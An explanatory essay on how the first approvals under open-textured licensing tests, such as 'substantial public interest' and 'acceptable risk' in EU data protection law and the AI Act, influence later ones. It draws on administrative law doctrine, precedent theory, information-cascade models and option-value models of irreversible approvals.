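# How the first approvals under vague AI licensing standards shape later ones

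## What a vague licensing test is, and which AI laws contain one

A licence, also called an approval, permit or authorisation, is official permission that an activity or product legally needs before it can go ahead. The law must state what an applicant has to satisfy, and legislators often use a phrase as broad as "substantial public interest" or "acceptable risk". Officials then work out what the phrase requires when the first applications arrive. People often claim that these early decisions also influence later ones, because later applicants and officials use them as a benchmark.

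The Danish football club Brøndby IF asked the country's data protection regulator for permission to scan the faces of everyone approaching its stadium, so that software could pick out people the club had banned. European law forbids this use of biometric data unless an exception applies. Consent did not qualify, because it has to be voluntary and a fan who refused would miss the match. That left the exception for "substantial public interest". No statute listed order at football grounds as an example of it, and nobody had decided such a case before. The regulator could ask how much violence the banned fans caused and how often the software picked out the wrong person, but the phrase does not specify how to weigh the answers. "There are no necessary right and wrong answers here", one Danish commentator told the US radio station WAMC. The regulator approved the request, and Identity Week reported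 that Brøndby was the first company in the country to secure such an approval.

### Open texture, rules and standards

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of why legal words leave some cases unsettled, in a 1958 essay and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture", a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. An open-textured test is a legal condition whose words leave the answer unsettled in many real cases.

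Hart traced the problem to two human limits. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their aims are partly unformed. Whoever wrote the park ban had weighed quiet against traffic, but not against children playing with toy cars. Hart argued that the person who first decides whether the ban covers a toy car makes the original aim more definite and settles what "vehicle" means under that rule. This is a limited version of the claim that first approvals shape later ones. Hart was describing how the first decision affects the meaning of a word, and his example doesn't cover the legal duty and habit that determine whether the next park-keeper follows that decision.

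A rule fixes the answer in advance, while a standard requires someone to work it out case by case. A ban on vehicles over 3.5 tonnes is close to a pure rule. "Substantial public interest" is a standard, and how it applies is doubtful in most cases. Legislators can make the same phrase more or less specific. The UK Parliament broke "substantial public interest" into a list of conditions, numbered up to 28, that includes anti-doping in sport and the publication of legal judgments. In *What are the substantial public interest conditions?*, the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, asks an organisation to identify the condition closest to its purpose. The Danish Parliament put the bare phrase into its own statute, with a note that officials should read it narrowly, and left the rest to their decisions, so a first approval has far more to settle in Denmark than in the UK.

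Legislators still have reasons to write standards. One is the limited foresight that Hart described, which detailed drafting does not cure. For example, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 defined "safety component", a term that helps determine which AI systems face the strictest duties. The EU legislature rewrote the definition in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explaining that the old one lacked the necessary clarity and risked covering too many systems.

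Vague words also help people who disagree to vote for the same text, as with the AI Act's clause on acceptable risk. The European Commission's 2021 draft required companies to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. The European Parliament proposed an explicit test of reasonableness. The final text contains neither, and scholars now dispute whether it lets a company weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes importing the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" from older safety regulation.

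Legislatures also choose vague words so that officials can ask more of applicants as the technology improves without going back to parliament. But if the first approvals fix the meaning of the test, the legislature loses that flexibility.

### The European tests and their status in December 2026

Four provisions of EU law set an open-textured test for uses of AI. Two of them use the same phrase.

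| Provision | Open-textured words | Who applies them first | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 9(2)(g) | "substantial public interest" | The organisation, or a regulator where national law demands prior approval | Applies, since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 9(5) | residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | The provider, sometimes with an outside assessor | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
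| AI Act, Article 46 | "exceptional reasons" | A national market surveillance authority | Applies, since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 59 | "substantial public interest" | The sandbox authority and the provider | Applies, since 2 August 2026, but many sandboxes may not open until 2027 |

The GDPR bans the processing of sensitive data, including health records and biometric data that identify people, and then lists exceptions. Point (g) of *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* lifts the ban where processing is "necessary for reasons of substantial public interest" and has a basis in EU or national law. That law must be proportionate to its aim and contain specific safeguards. National law, not the GDPR, decides whether anyone must apply for a licence under this point. Denmark requires prior authorisation for controllers that are not public authorities.

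Article 9(5) of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and AI that works as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires risk management measures that leave a residual risk, for each hazard and for the system overall, which "is judged to be acceptable". The clause does not specify who makes this judgment. Providers must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those they cannot eliminate, then inform and where appropriate train the organisations that use the system. They must also test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand, as the Act sets no thresholds for these tests.

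This provision would have applied to most of the systems concerned from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. By the time someone has to say what residual risk is acceptable, many products that nobody assessed under the test will already be in use, and applicants will probably point to them.

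Article 46 creates a true but unusual licence. It lets a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, allow a high-risk system onto the market before its maker has finished the conformity assessment, the normal procedure for demonstrating compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 46* gives the grounds as "exceptional reasons" of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

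The authority must still conclude, with less evidence than a complete assessment would supply, that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including acceptable residual risk. It then informs the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the law treats the authorisation as justified, even if none has written an opinion. An objection leads to consultations and a Commission decision, and the national authority must withdraw an authorisation that the Commission finds unjustified. The authorisation covers only the territory of the member state that issued it. In urgent cases, police and civil protection bodies may start using the system before they apply, and submit the application during or after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

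The Omnibus did not postpone the exception in Article 46, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the provider's duty to put the system through a conformity assessment are in a postponed part of the Act. The exception is therefore in force before the rule, and an authority that received a request today would have little to make an exception from.

Article 59 concerns regulatory sandboxes, controlled programmes in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. Inside a sandbox, a developer may reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The European Commission's *Article 59* sets ten conditions, all of which the developer must meet. The system must serve "substantial public interest" in at least one of five areas, which run from public health to the efficiency of public administration. The developer must need the personal data because anonymised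 or synthetic data would not work, keep the data in an isolated environment, and delete them at the end. The processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data are used. The five areas narrow the meaning of "substantial public interest" but leave it unclear, since many developers could claim that their projects improve public services.

Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open at least one sandbox each, a year later than the original deadline, so Article 59 is in force in some places where nobody can use it yet. When the sandboxes open, their staff will have earlier decisions to draw on, because *Recital 140* ties Article 59 to Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, under which regulators have been deciding cases since 2018.

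### Licences and duties to self-assess

These four provisions differ in who makes the decision, which matters for any argument about first approvals. In a licensing system, an official approves the activity before it starts, and the decision leaves a record that others may be able to consult. Under a duty to self-assess, the company decides for itself and goes ahead, and an official reviews that decision later, if at all.

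The EU AI Act mostly leaves providers to apply the test in Article 9(5) themselves. Schuett, in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the draft as making providers responsible for reducing risks to an acceptable level. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment alone. Some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need outside certification, go to a notified body, an independent assessor that the state has designated. Where the provider cannot sell without that body's certificate, the certificate works much like a licence. Elsewhere, the first judgement that a risk is "acceptable" will be in an internal company document that other companies never see and so can hardly copy.

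Sandboxes fall between the two. Article 59 does not name anyone who must certify the public interest, but a developer gets in only after agreeing a plan with the authority, and data protection authorities take part in supervision. Under Article 57 of the Act, the authority must give each participant an exit report, and the bodies that later assess the product must take that report positively into account. An assessor could therefore adopt the sandbox authority's early view of what is good enough without examining the question afresh.

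The AI Act does not require a licence for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The US government made its first decisions on such models only in 2026.

Legislatures and standards bodies can also settle what a vague test means, before or after the first approvals. The ninth recital of the Omnibus declares that detecting and correcting bias in AI is a substantial public interest, a question that a regulator's first case might otherwise have decided. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows the EU's harmonised technical standards is presumed to comply. These standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines in 2025 and a single published standard, on quality management. If the remaining standards appear before December 2027, they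 may do more than any early certificate to define acceptable risk. Otherwise, that will be left largely to the early certificates.

### What it would mean for a first approval to set the bar

The bar is the evidence the authority requires from an applicant, the conditions it imposes, and the scope of use it allows. For the football club, the evidence might be incident records and error rates for the software. A condition might be that the club must immediately delete every face that matches nobody on the list. The scope would cover the matches and entrances where the club may use the software, and whose names may go on the list.

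The evidence, conditions and scope of an approval can change independently. A second club might submit much the same evidence as the first, accept a stricter deletion rule, and win permission to scan at away matches as well. The conditions would then be stricter and the scope wider, with little change in the evidence, so anyone asking whether the standard had dropped would need to say which part they meant.

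If first approvals set the standard for later ones, later decisions would have come out differently had the first gone another way. Nobody can observe that directly, so the evidence has to come from the later decisions themselves. Decisions that match the first support the claim only weakly on their own, because careful officials who receive similar applications will reach similar results without any influence from the first. The match counts for more when the written reasons rely on the earlier decision and the authority asks for little new evidence.

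If officials loosen the standard after the first approval, that supports the idea that each applicant treats the last approval as a starting point and asks for slightly more, but it counts against the idea that the first decision sets a fixed standard. Tightening counts against both ideas, at least where officials can raise their demands freely. If they can do so only after explaining at length why the first decision no longer holds, that decision still has some influence. If later officials ignore the first decision and their results vary with no relation to it, the claim that first approvals shape later ones fails for that field.

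The EU's arrangements allow a better comparison than most because many authorities will apply the same wording. Suppose the first sandbox project in one country happens to be approved on little evidence, while the first in another faces a demanding review. If the two authorities still treat similar applicants that differently years later, the wording of the law cannot explain the gap. Differences in staff, money and political mood might explain it, so a fair test would have to allow for them.

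First applicants are not a random sample either. EDPS (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor's comments on draft sandbox rules, describes authorities that may prioritize particular sectors each year, based on their resources, and may find that an application does not fit. Companies with strong files and good lawyers also tend to apply early. A first approval may therefore rest on better evidence than usual, and a later decline in evidence could reflect weaker applicants rather than eroding standards. Under Article 46, however, the first file will probably be thinner than later ones, because an emergency prompts the application and the authority decides before the full assessment is complete.

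## Legal theory: when an agency is held to its earlier decisions

A thin file in the first case matters later mainly because courts in the US and the EU usually expect an agency to address that case when it explains its second decision. Much of what people call the force of precedent comes from this expectation, since the agency is still free to decide the second case differently.

### How one decision reaches the next

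The leading American case, *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, began when a utility holding company asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve its reorganisation. The company's managers bought preferred shares while the SEC was considering the plan, and the SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company as other holders could. No rule prohibited the purchases. The Supreme Court set the refusal aside in 1943 because the SEC had based it on older court rulings that did not support it. The SEC then reached the same result by relying on its own experience with the statute, and the Supreme Court upheld that second refusal in 1947.

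Under the rulings in this litigation, agencies may make policy case by case, since the choice between a general rule and individual decisions "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". But they must state their grounds when they decide, because a court will uphold a decision only on the grounds the agency actually relied on.

Some statutes take away an agency's freedom to choose between making policy by rule and by individual decision. Lawson and Postell (2023), in *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*, give the example of the Environmental Protection Agency, which can set pollution standards only by rule. In the published version of the article (2024), they call what they acknowledge is the conventional reading of the 1947 Chenery II ruling "a serious overreading" and argue that lawmaking by individual decision is constitutionally doubtful.

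An agency's decision affects later ones through the reasons given for it. Suppose a regulator licenses the first delivery drone to fly over a town after 500 hours of test flights, and explains that a drone so light would rarely kill anyone if it fell. Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) observes that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports, and this one covers every light drone. A second company then applies with a light drone and 500 hours of tests, and quotes the explanation. The regulator's engineers would now prefer 2,000 hours. The regulator can ask for them, but it must explain why 500 was enough last year and isn't now, and that explanation has to survive a lawsuit, whereas approving on the old terms takes a sentence. The company also has more reason to sue over a refusal than any single resident has to sue over a licence, so most of the legal risk comes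 from raising the requirement.

### What an American agency must explain

US law bans "indecent" language from broadcasts. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator, first defined the banned speech in 1975. It then enforced the ban cautiously but more widely over time, according to *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.*, a case summary by the free speech organisation FIRE. In 2004 the FCC decided for the first time that a single stray expletive could violate the ban. Broadcasters objected that it had not justified this change.

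Under the Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency that changes its position must ordinarily show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons for the new policy. It does not have to convince a court that these reasons are better than the reasons for the old policy. It may have to give a more detailed explanation if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones, or if people have relied on the old policy.

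This is a light burden for the drone regulator, which could probably meet it by admitting that 500 hours used to be enough and adding a paragraph about two crashes since then. The FCC moved a long way from its early practice on "indecent" in under thirty years, and the Court let it, which is also evidence that the first reading of a vague word does not set the standard permanently.

An agency can still fail this easy test. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security began DACA, a programme that deferred the deportation of people who had arrived in the US as children and made them eligible for some benefits. The department later decided to end it. Everyone in the case agreed that it could, but in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) the Supreme Court set the decision aside as "arbitrary and capricious", the usual ground on which US courts reject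 poorly reasoned agency action. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Department of Homeland Security v. Regents*, the acting secretary had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping the benefits, or whether anyone had legitimately relied on the programme. The programme survived because the department had not explained its decision well enough, and the Court never decided whether DACA was lawful.

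*Regents* concerned ending an existing programme, which is harder to justify than treating a new applicant more strictly. *Disinterest in Reliance Interests* (2021) describes the duty to weigh reliance as well settled, especially where the losses are financial. A company that built a factory in reliance on its licence therefore has a much stronger claim than a rival that only knew the licence had been granted. Reliance protects the first licence more than the standard used to grant it, although the difference shrinks if later applicants base their plans on the first decision, for instance by stopping their tests at 500 hours.

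### Equal treatment in the EU

EU courts start from the applicant's right to equal treatment. The Polish publisher Technopol applied in 2005 to register "1000" as an EU trade mark for its magazines, some of which contained puzzles. The EU's trade mark office refused because buyers would read the number as a description of the contents, such as 1,000 puzzles. Technopol listed signs the office had accepted that would have failed on the same reasoning, and argued that an authority handling so many cases must apply the law the same way each time.

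The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, accepted part of this argument in *Agencja Wydawnicza Technopol v OHIM* (2011), though Technopol lost. The court held that the office must take its decisions on similar applications into account and consider "with especial care" whether to decide the same way. But equal treatment has to respect the law, so an applicant cannot rely on "a possibly unlawful act committed to the benefit of someone else". The office must also examine every application fully on its own facts.

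The duty to give reasons still helped later applicants. In *EUIPO v Puma* (2018), Puma had pointed the EU's trade mark office (formerly OHIM) to earlier decisions that recognised the reputation of its marks. The CJEU held that the office was free to examine each case afresh but still had to give reasons, and that this duty mattered even more when a party relied on relevant earlier decisions.

An authority can escape a bad first decision by showing that it was unlawful, but this is harder under a vaguer test. The trade mark office could treat an earlier registration of a descriptive sign as a mistake. An authority that applies "substantial public interest" can seldom say the same about its first approval, because the phrase allows a range of answers and a generous one is rarely illegal. However, a vaguer test also makes it easier to find a relevant difference between two applicants. The trade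 mark office relied on such a difference when it argued that Technopol's examples involved entirely different signs and goods.

The case concerned how one office treated its own past decisions, so it doesn't settle whether an authority in one member state must give the same care to approvals from another. That question will matter when 27 countries start running AI sandboxes.

### Courts, legislatures and new facts

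For forty years US courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. They called this *Chevron* deference, after the 1984 case that introduced it. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this practice. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they still defer to agencies on policy and on facts.

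How the 2024 ruling affects a licensing test depends on whether Congress left the agency to decide what the vague phrase requires. If "acceptable risk" has a single best meaning, a court can determine it and reject the reading used in the first approvals, and the agency cannot then return to that reading. If Congress wanted the agency to decide how much risk is acceptable, the court checks only that the agency stays within its authority and reasons sensibly. Most vague licensing tests are probably of this second kind. As the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) explains, *Chevron* never governed the standards that agencies set under discretion Congress had expressly given them, so the 2024 ruling changes little for such tests.

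An agency's first reading of a statute still has a small advantage in court. Judges may still consult the agency's interpretation, and the Court considered it more useful when the agency adopted it around the time the statute passed and has kept it since.

Legislatures can end a first approval's influence by rewriting the licensing standard. But standards are often vague because legislators disagreed about them, and they will probably still disagree when the first approvals turn out badly.

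A regulator can depart from its earlier decisions more easily when it has new facts. If a light drone kills somebody, the regulator can cite the death as its reason for requiring 2,000 hours, and a court probably wouldn't object. But someone has to collect the facts. If a licence doesn't require the company to report near misses, the regulator has only the information it had on the first day, and so nothing new to cite.

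### Whether early cases make good rules

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between a rule and a standard as a choice between defining the law before people act and defining it afterwards. How detailed the law should be is a separate question. Defining the law in advance is worth the effort when the same situation will come up often, because officials then do the hard thinking only once.

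Suppose a full study of drone safety would take the regulator 2,000 staff-days and cut the work on each application from 100 staff-days to 20. The study would save time overall only after 25 applications. If officials instead skip the study and copy their first decision, the first application takes 100 days and each later one takes 20, so copying takes less time than doing the study however many applications arrive. An agency with a tight budget will find this hard to resist. The copied decision then becomes, in effect, a rule based on 100 days of work on one drone instead of 2,000 days on drones in general.

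Schauer doubts that such rules are good. He draws on psychological research into how people judge a whole class from the example in front of them. They overestimate how typical a vivid case is, stay too close to the first case they considered even when they know about this tendency, and look in later cases for the features that stood out in the first. Having to decide the case probably makes these errors worse.

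Schauer's best-known example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama official had won a libel verdict against the newspaper over support for the civil rights movement. The Supreme Court, which had almost no experience of libel, adopted a rule that made it very difficult for public officials to win. No other country endorsed the rule in the following forty years. Schauer argues that the same judges would almost certainly have written a different rule if someone had asked them for one on libelling public figures, though he does not argue that the rule they adopted was wrong. He admits that his examples show the distortion is possible but cannot show how common it is.

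Schauer thinks such mistakes last. Once a precedent makes the outcome of similar cases fairly clear, people settle or never sue, and the court gets few chances to reconsider. Similarly, if the first drone licensing decision is too strict, the companies that could have shown this may never apply. A lax decision at least brings in more applications, and so more chances to reconsider, though no applicant will ask the regulator to be stricter. Schauer advises deciding first cases narrowly, giving narrow reasons or none, and waiting for more cases before announcing anything general.

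Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts most of this but thinks precedent also corrects the bias. Judges who have to search earlier cases see a wider range of facts than the dispute before them presents, and judges who reason by analogy tend to change the law in small steps. She concedes that both habits repeat old errors. Her remedy is weakest for first approvals, when the only earlier decisions to search are from neighbouring fields.

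Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, replies that people who write rules in the abstract make their own mistakes. Congress passed the RICO statute to fight the mafia, but prosecutors and private parties later used it in ways that nobody had foreseen. He concludes that neither writing rules in the abstract nor building them from cases is always better. Schauer and Zeckhauser, in *The Trouble with Cases*, find that rule-makers, too, increasingly respond to notorious and unrepresentative events when they write general rules.

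The Court also defended learning from individual decisions in *Chenery*, because an agency may not know enough about a new problem to write a sensible rule at first. This works only while officials treat their early decisions as provisional, which gets a little harder each time an applicant quotes the first licence. Anyone persuaded by the Court's argument therefore has good reason to follow Schauer's advice about narrow reasons too.

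All of this assumes that first cases arise more or less by chance, which Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) gives reasons to doubt. It distinguishes people who go to court once from "repeat players" such as insurers, who go often and care about the rule as well as the result. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999) describes how repeat players can "play for rules" by quietly settling cases that might set a bad precedent and fighting the others. They also get to know officials such as hearing examiners.

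A drone company with five models could do something similar. It could submit the lightest first, withdraw any application heading for refusal, and later use the reasons for the first approval to argue for approving the heavier models. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* reports that a large body of research confirms the relative success of repeat players. However, that research mostly compares how often organisations and individuals win, rather than whether they choose which case goes first. The regulator is also a repeat player, and can encourage an early applicant with a strong file.

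### Precedent by statute, by reasons and by habit

One way to tell how an earlier decision constrains an official is to ask what would happen if she ignored it.

Sometimes a statute requires an official to take earlier decisions into account. For example, a US maker of medical devices can obtain clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already on the market. Congress wrote that comparison into the statute, so the official has to make it.

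Under *Fox*, *Regents* and *Technopol*, an official may depart from her agency's earlier decision, but a court can send the new decision back if she does not explain why. The force of this duty to give reasons depends on how likely a lawsuit is and on whether the agency publishes its decisions.

Earlier decisions can shape later ones through habit, without any legal rule. Officials reuse the checklist from the last file, applicants copy the layout of the last successful application, and new staff learn the job from old cases. An official who ignored these habits would have extra work and might puzzle some colleagues, but would not have to answer to a court for it.

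The three can look identical in approval statistics, since each can produce a run of similar decisions. Written reasons help to separate them, because officials who have a duty to explain tend to cite the earlier decision and say how the new case compares. If decisions change when experienced officials leave, even though the law and the applicants have stayed the same, habit was probably keeping the earlier decisions similar.

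## Formal models: copying earlier decisions and acting before the facts are known

An official may also follow an earlier decision because it is evidence about a product. If a competent colleague in another country has examined and approved the product, it is probably fine, and she would be foolish to ignore the approval. Economists have shown how this sensible reasoning can lead one official after another into the same mistake. They have also worked out when an authority should delay a decision it cannot undo.

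### Information cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the standard model of copying. Suppose that aviation authorities in several countries decide, one after another, whether to license the same light drone. Before any testing, the drone is equally likely to be safe enough or not. Each authority runs an independent test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. It knows what earlier authorities decided, but not what their tests showed. It wants only to be right, and it tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

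The first authority has only its own test to go on, so it approves if the result is favourable, and every later authority can infer that result from its decision. Suppose the first authority approves. If the second authority's test is also favourable, it approves too. If its test is unfavourable, the two results cancel out and it decides by tossing a coin.

Suppose the first two authorities have approved the drone, and the third authority's test is unfavourable. The chance of two approvals was 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595 if the drone is safe and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195 if it is unsafe. Multiplying these by the chance of an unfavourable third test, 0.3 if the drone is safe and 0.7 if it is unsafe, gives 0.1785 and 0.1365. The probability that the drone is safe is therefore 0.1785 / (0.1785 + 0.1365), or 57%, so the third authority approves it despite its own test result.

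The third authority would also have approved after a favourable test, so the fourth learns nothing from its decision. The fourth is then in the same position as the third, and so is every authority after it. Economists call this an information cascade: people rationally follow earlier decisions regardless of their own information. Two initial refusals lead to a run of refusals in the same way. If the first two authorities disagree, which happens 21% of the time, the third is in the same position as the first.

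To find how often the run is wrong, suppose the drone is unsafe. The first two authorities both approve with a probability of 0.195 and both refuse with a probability of 0.595. If they disagree, the next pair faces the same odds, so the line eventually settles on approval in 24.7% of cases (0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595)). An authority working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a hundred authorities in a row do only slightly better than one. If eleven authorities pooled their test results and went with the majority, they would be wrong only 7.8% of the time. Even three authorities pooling their results would be wrong less often (21.6%) than an endless line of authorities that see only each other's decisions.

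Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch proved that later decision-makers do better when the first is slightly less accurate than they are. Suppose the first authority's test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. The second authority then defers to the first even when its own test gives the opposite result, and so does everyone after it, so the whole line is wrong 29% of the time. If the first test is right only 69% of the time, the second authority trusts its own result instead, so the third has more information, and the line ends up wrong in about 20% of cases. They think that in practice the best-informed person will often go first, because she gains least from waiting. A well-regarded agency that moves first could therefore do more to stop others from learning than a mediocre one would.

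### What publishing reasons changes

The 1992 paper compares this outcome with one in which each authority can also see the earlier test results. The first three authorities decide as before. The third still approves after two favourable tests and an unfavourable one of its own, but its bad result is now on record. If the fourth authority's test is also bad, the count is two against two and it tosses a coin, where before it would have approved automatically. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the thirty years of research that followed, explains that when people share their evidence, it keeps growing and they eventually settle on the right answer. When they see only each other's actions, their inferences stop becoming more accurate after a few decisions.

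Published reasons are especially helpful for exposing weak approvals. In about 27% of the cases in which the first two authorities approve, the second had an unfavourable test and approved by coin toss. This would be visible in a published test report but not in the verdict alone.

For this to work, the reasons have to include what the reviewer found, even findings that weigh against the decision. An approval that cites only the approvals of others adds no evidence. Publishing full test reports is compatible with Schauer's advice to give narrow reasons, because that advice was about broad principles. An authority can publish all its test data and still say very little about what "acceptable risk" means in general.

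Another remedy is for some reviewers to decide without looking at earlier decisions. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, proved that wrong cascades can be avoided if decision-makers occasionally rely only on their own information. The best rate for doing this falls as decisions accumulate, so the hundredth reviewer would be about a tenth as likely to do it as the tenth.

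### One agency and many products

The model describes many reviewers answering the same question. In most licensing, a single agency decides on different products, so the model applies less well in several ways.

An official who wonders why her predecessor approved the first drone can look up the test results in the agency's files, so a true cascade can happen inside one agency only if nobody reads them or the file doesn't record the doubts. The model fits better when separate authorities consider the same product, as they may when a company asks several EU member states for emergency authorisations under Article 46 of the AI Act.

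Earlier verdicts are also less informative when the product is different. Suppose two authorities have approved one drone, and a third has an unfavourable test of a similar model. The third should copy the approvals only if the chance that both drones deserve the same answer is above about 90%, and otherwise trust its own test. Officials who copy verdicts on less similar products need some other reason, such as a legal duty or a wish to save time.

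The model leaves out the cost of a review, and that cost does make copying more likely. The 2021 survey notes that people are more inclined to follow their predecessors when they have to pay for their own information.

Finally, the model allows only approval or refusal, while a licence also sets conditions and scope, which reveal more about the authority's view. If an authority approves the drone but demands 2,000 more hours of tests, the others learn that it had doubts. The 1992 paper cites a proof by the economist In Ho Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. Cascades are therefore more plausible in decisions about whether to license a product than in decisions about the licence's terms.

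### Approving something that cannot be undone

Each authority in the cascade model must decide immediately on the evidence it has, but a real authority can often wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, separately worked out the value of waiting when a decision is permanent. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He showed that a planner who treats the average outcome as certain will make permanent decisions too often, even if she is indifferent to risk.

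Suppose a new weedkiller has a 60% chance of being harmless and bringing farmers a gain of 100, and a 40% chance of building up in groundwater and causing a net loss of 120. Nobody can remove it once it is in the water. A year's study would show whether it is harmless, but the delay would reduce the gain by a tenth.

| Choice | If harmless (60%) | If harmful (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
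| Approve now, permanently | +100 | −120 | 12 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then approve | +90 | −120 | 6 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, then decide | +90 | 0 | 54 |
| Approve now, revoke after a loss of 15 | +100 | −15 | 54 |

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the first row with doing nothing and favors approval, because 12 is more than zero. Waiting for the study is worth more, 54, because the authority can then refuse in the bad case. The delay itself only loses money. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) separates the effect of delay from the effect of learning. Waiting is worth 6 if the authority learns nothing and 54 if it learns the truth. The difference of 48 is the "quasi-option value", the value of learning for someone who has kept the choice open.

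If the authority can't learn more, it should approve once it is 55% sure that the weedkiller is harmless. If it could have the answer in a year, it should approve now only if it is more than 92% sure. Even a study that gave the right answer only 60% of the time would make waiting slightly better than approving at once.

This conclusion depends on how much is lost by waiting. In the example, waiting is no longer the better choice when a year's delay destroys more than 80% of the gain, as it might for a drug whose patients will die within the year. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied such cases, in which failing to act does the permanent damage and the same reasoning favours acting early. The reasoning also applies, though not always, to decisions of degree, such as how much land to build on. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*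 reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits this year for benefits later.

### When only use reveals the harm

The biggest assumption is that the authority learns by waiting. OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance. If the weedkiller's effect on groundwater shows up only on working farms, waiting is worth 6, which is less than even immediate approval.

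Economists have reached different conclusions about how fast to adopt AI, partly because they make different assumptions about how society learns of its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a new technology's dangers over time, however many people use it. They conclude that adoption should be gradual, because if every industry switched at once and a disaster followed, many could not switch back. Each industry should adopt the technology only once society is confident enough in its safety, and those where it could do least damage should go first. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that only use reveals harm, and that wider use is more likely to reveal it. Learning then generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse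 it.

Gans's assumption can be applied to the weedkiller example. Suppose the authority permanently licenses the weedkiller for a share of farms, and the chance of detecting any harm within the year equals that share. If no harm appears, the authority extends the licence to the rest. Licensing about 56% of farms first is best, with an expected value of 21, compared with 12 for approving it everywhere and 6 for waiting. The best first approval therefore ranges from no farms to more than half of them, depending only on how the authority expects to learn.

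A small trial that reliably revealed the harm would do much better. If use on a tenth of farms were enough to settle the question, the expected value would be about 50, close to the 54 for a perfect study. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends a similar scheme for AI systems. The regulator first chooses whether to release a system immediately or test it on a limited group of users. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the system more widely or withdraw it. The paper finds testing valuable when uncertainty is high and the release is reversible.

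### Revocable approvals

An authority that can revoke its approval may be able to learn the facts without delaying. Suppose it approves the weedkiller now, monitors the groundwater, and bans the product if residues appear. In the good case it gets the full gain of 100. In the bad case it loses whatever harm occurs before the ban, L, so the expected value is 60 − 0.4 × L. This exceeds the 54 from waiting only if L is below 15, an eighth of the loss from a permanent approval.

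The calculation also assumes that the authority always revokes when it should. If it sometimes fails to revoke and suffers the full loss of 120, then even with no early harm it has to revoke in more than seven out of eight bad cases for approval to beat waiting. A legal power to revoke isn't enough to make an approval revocable in this sense, and agencies' actual withdrawal records are a better guide to whether it is.

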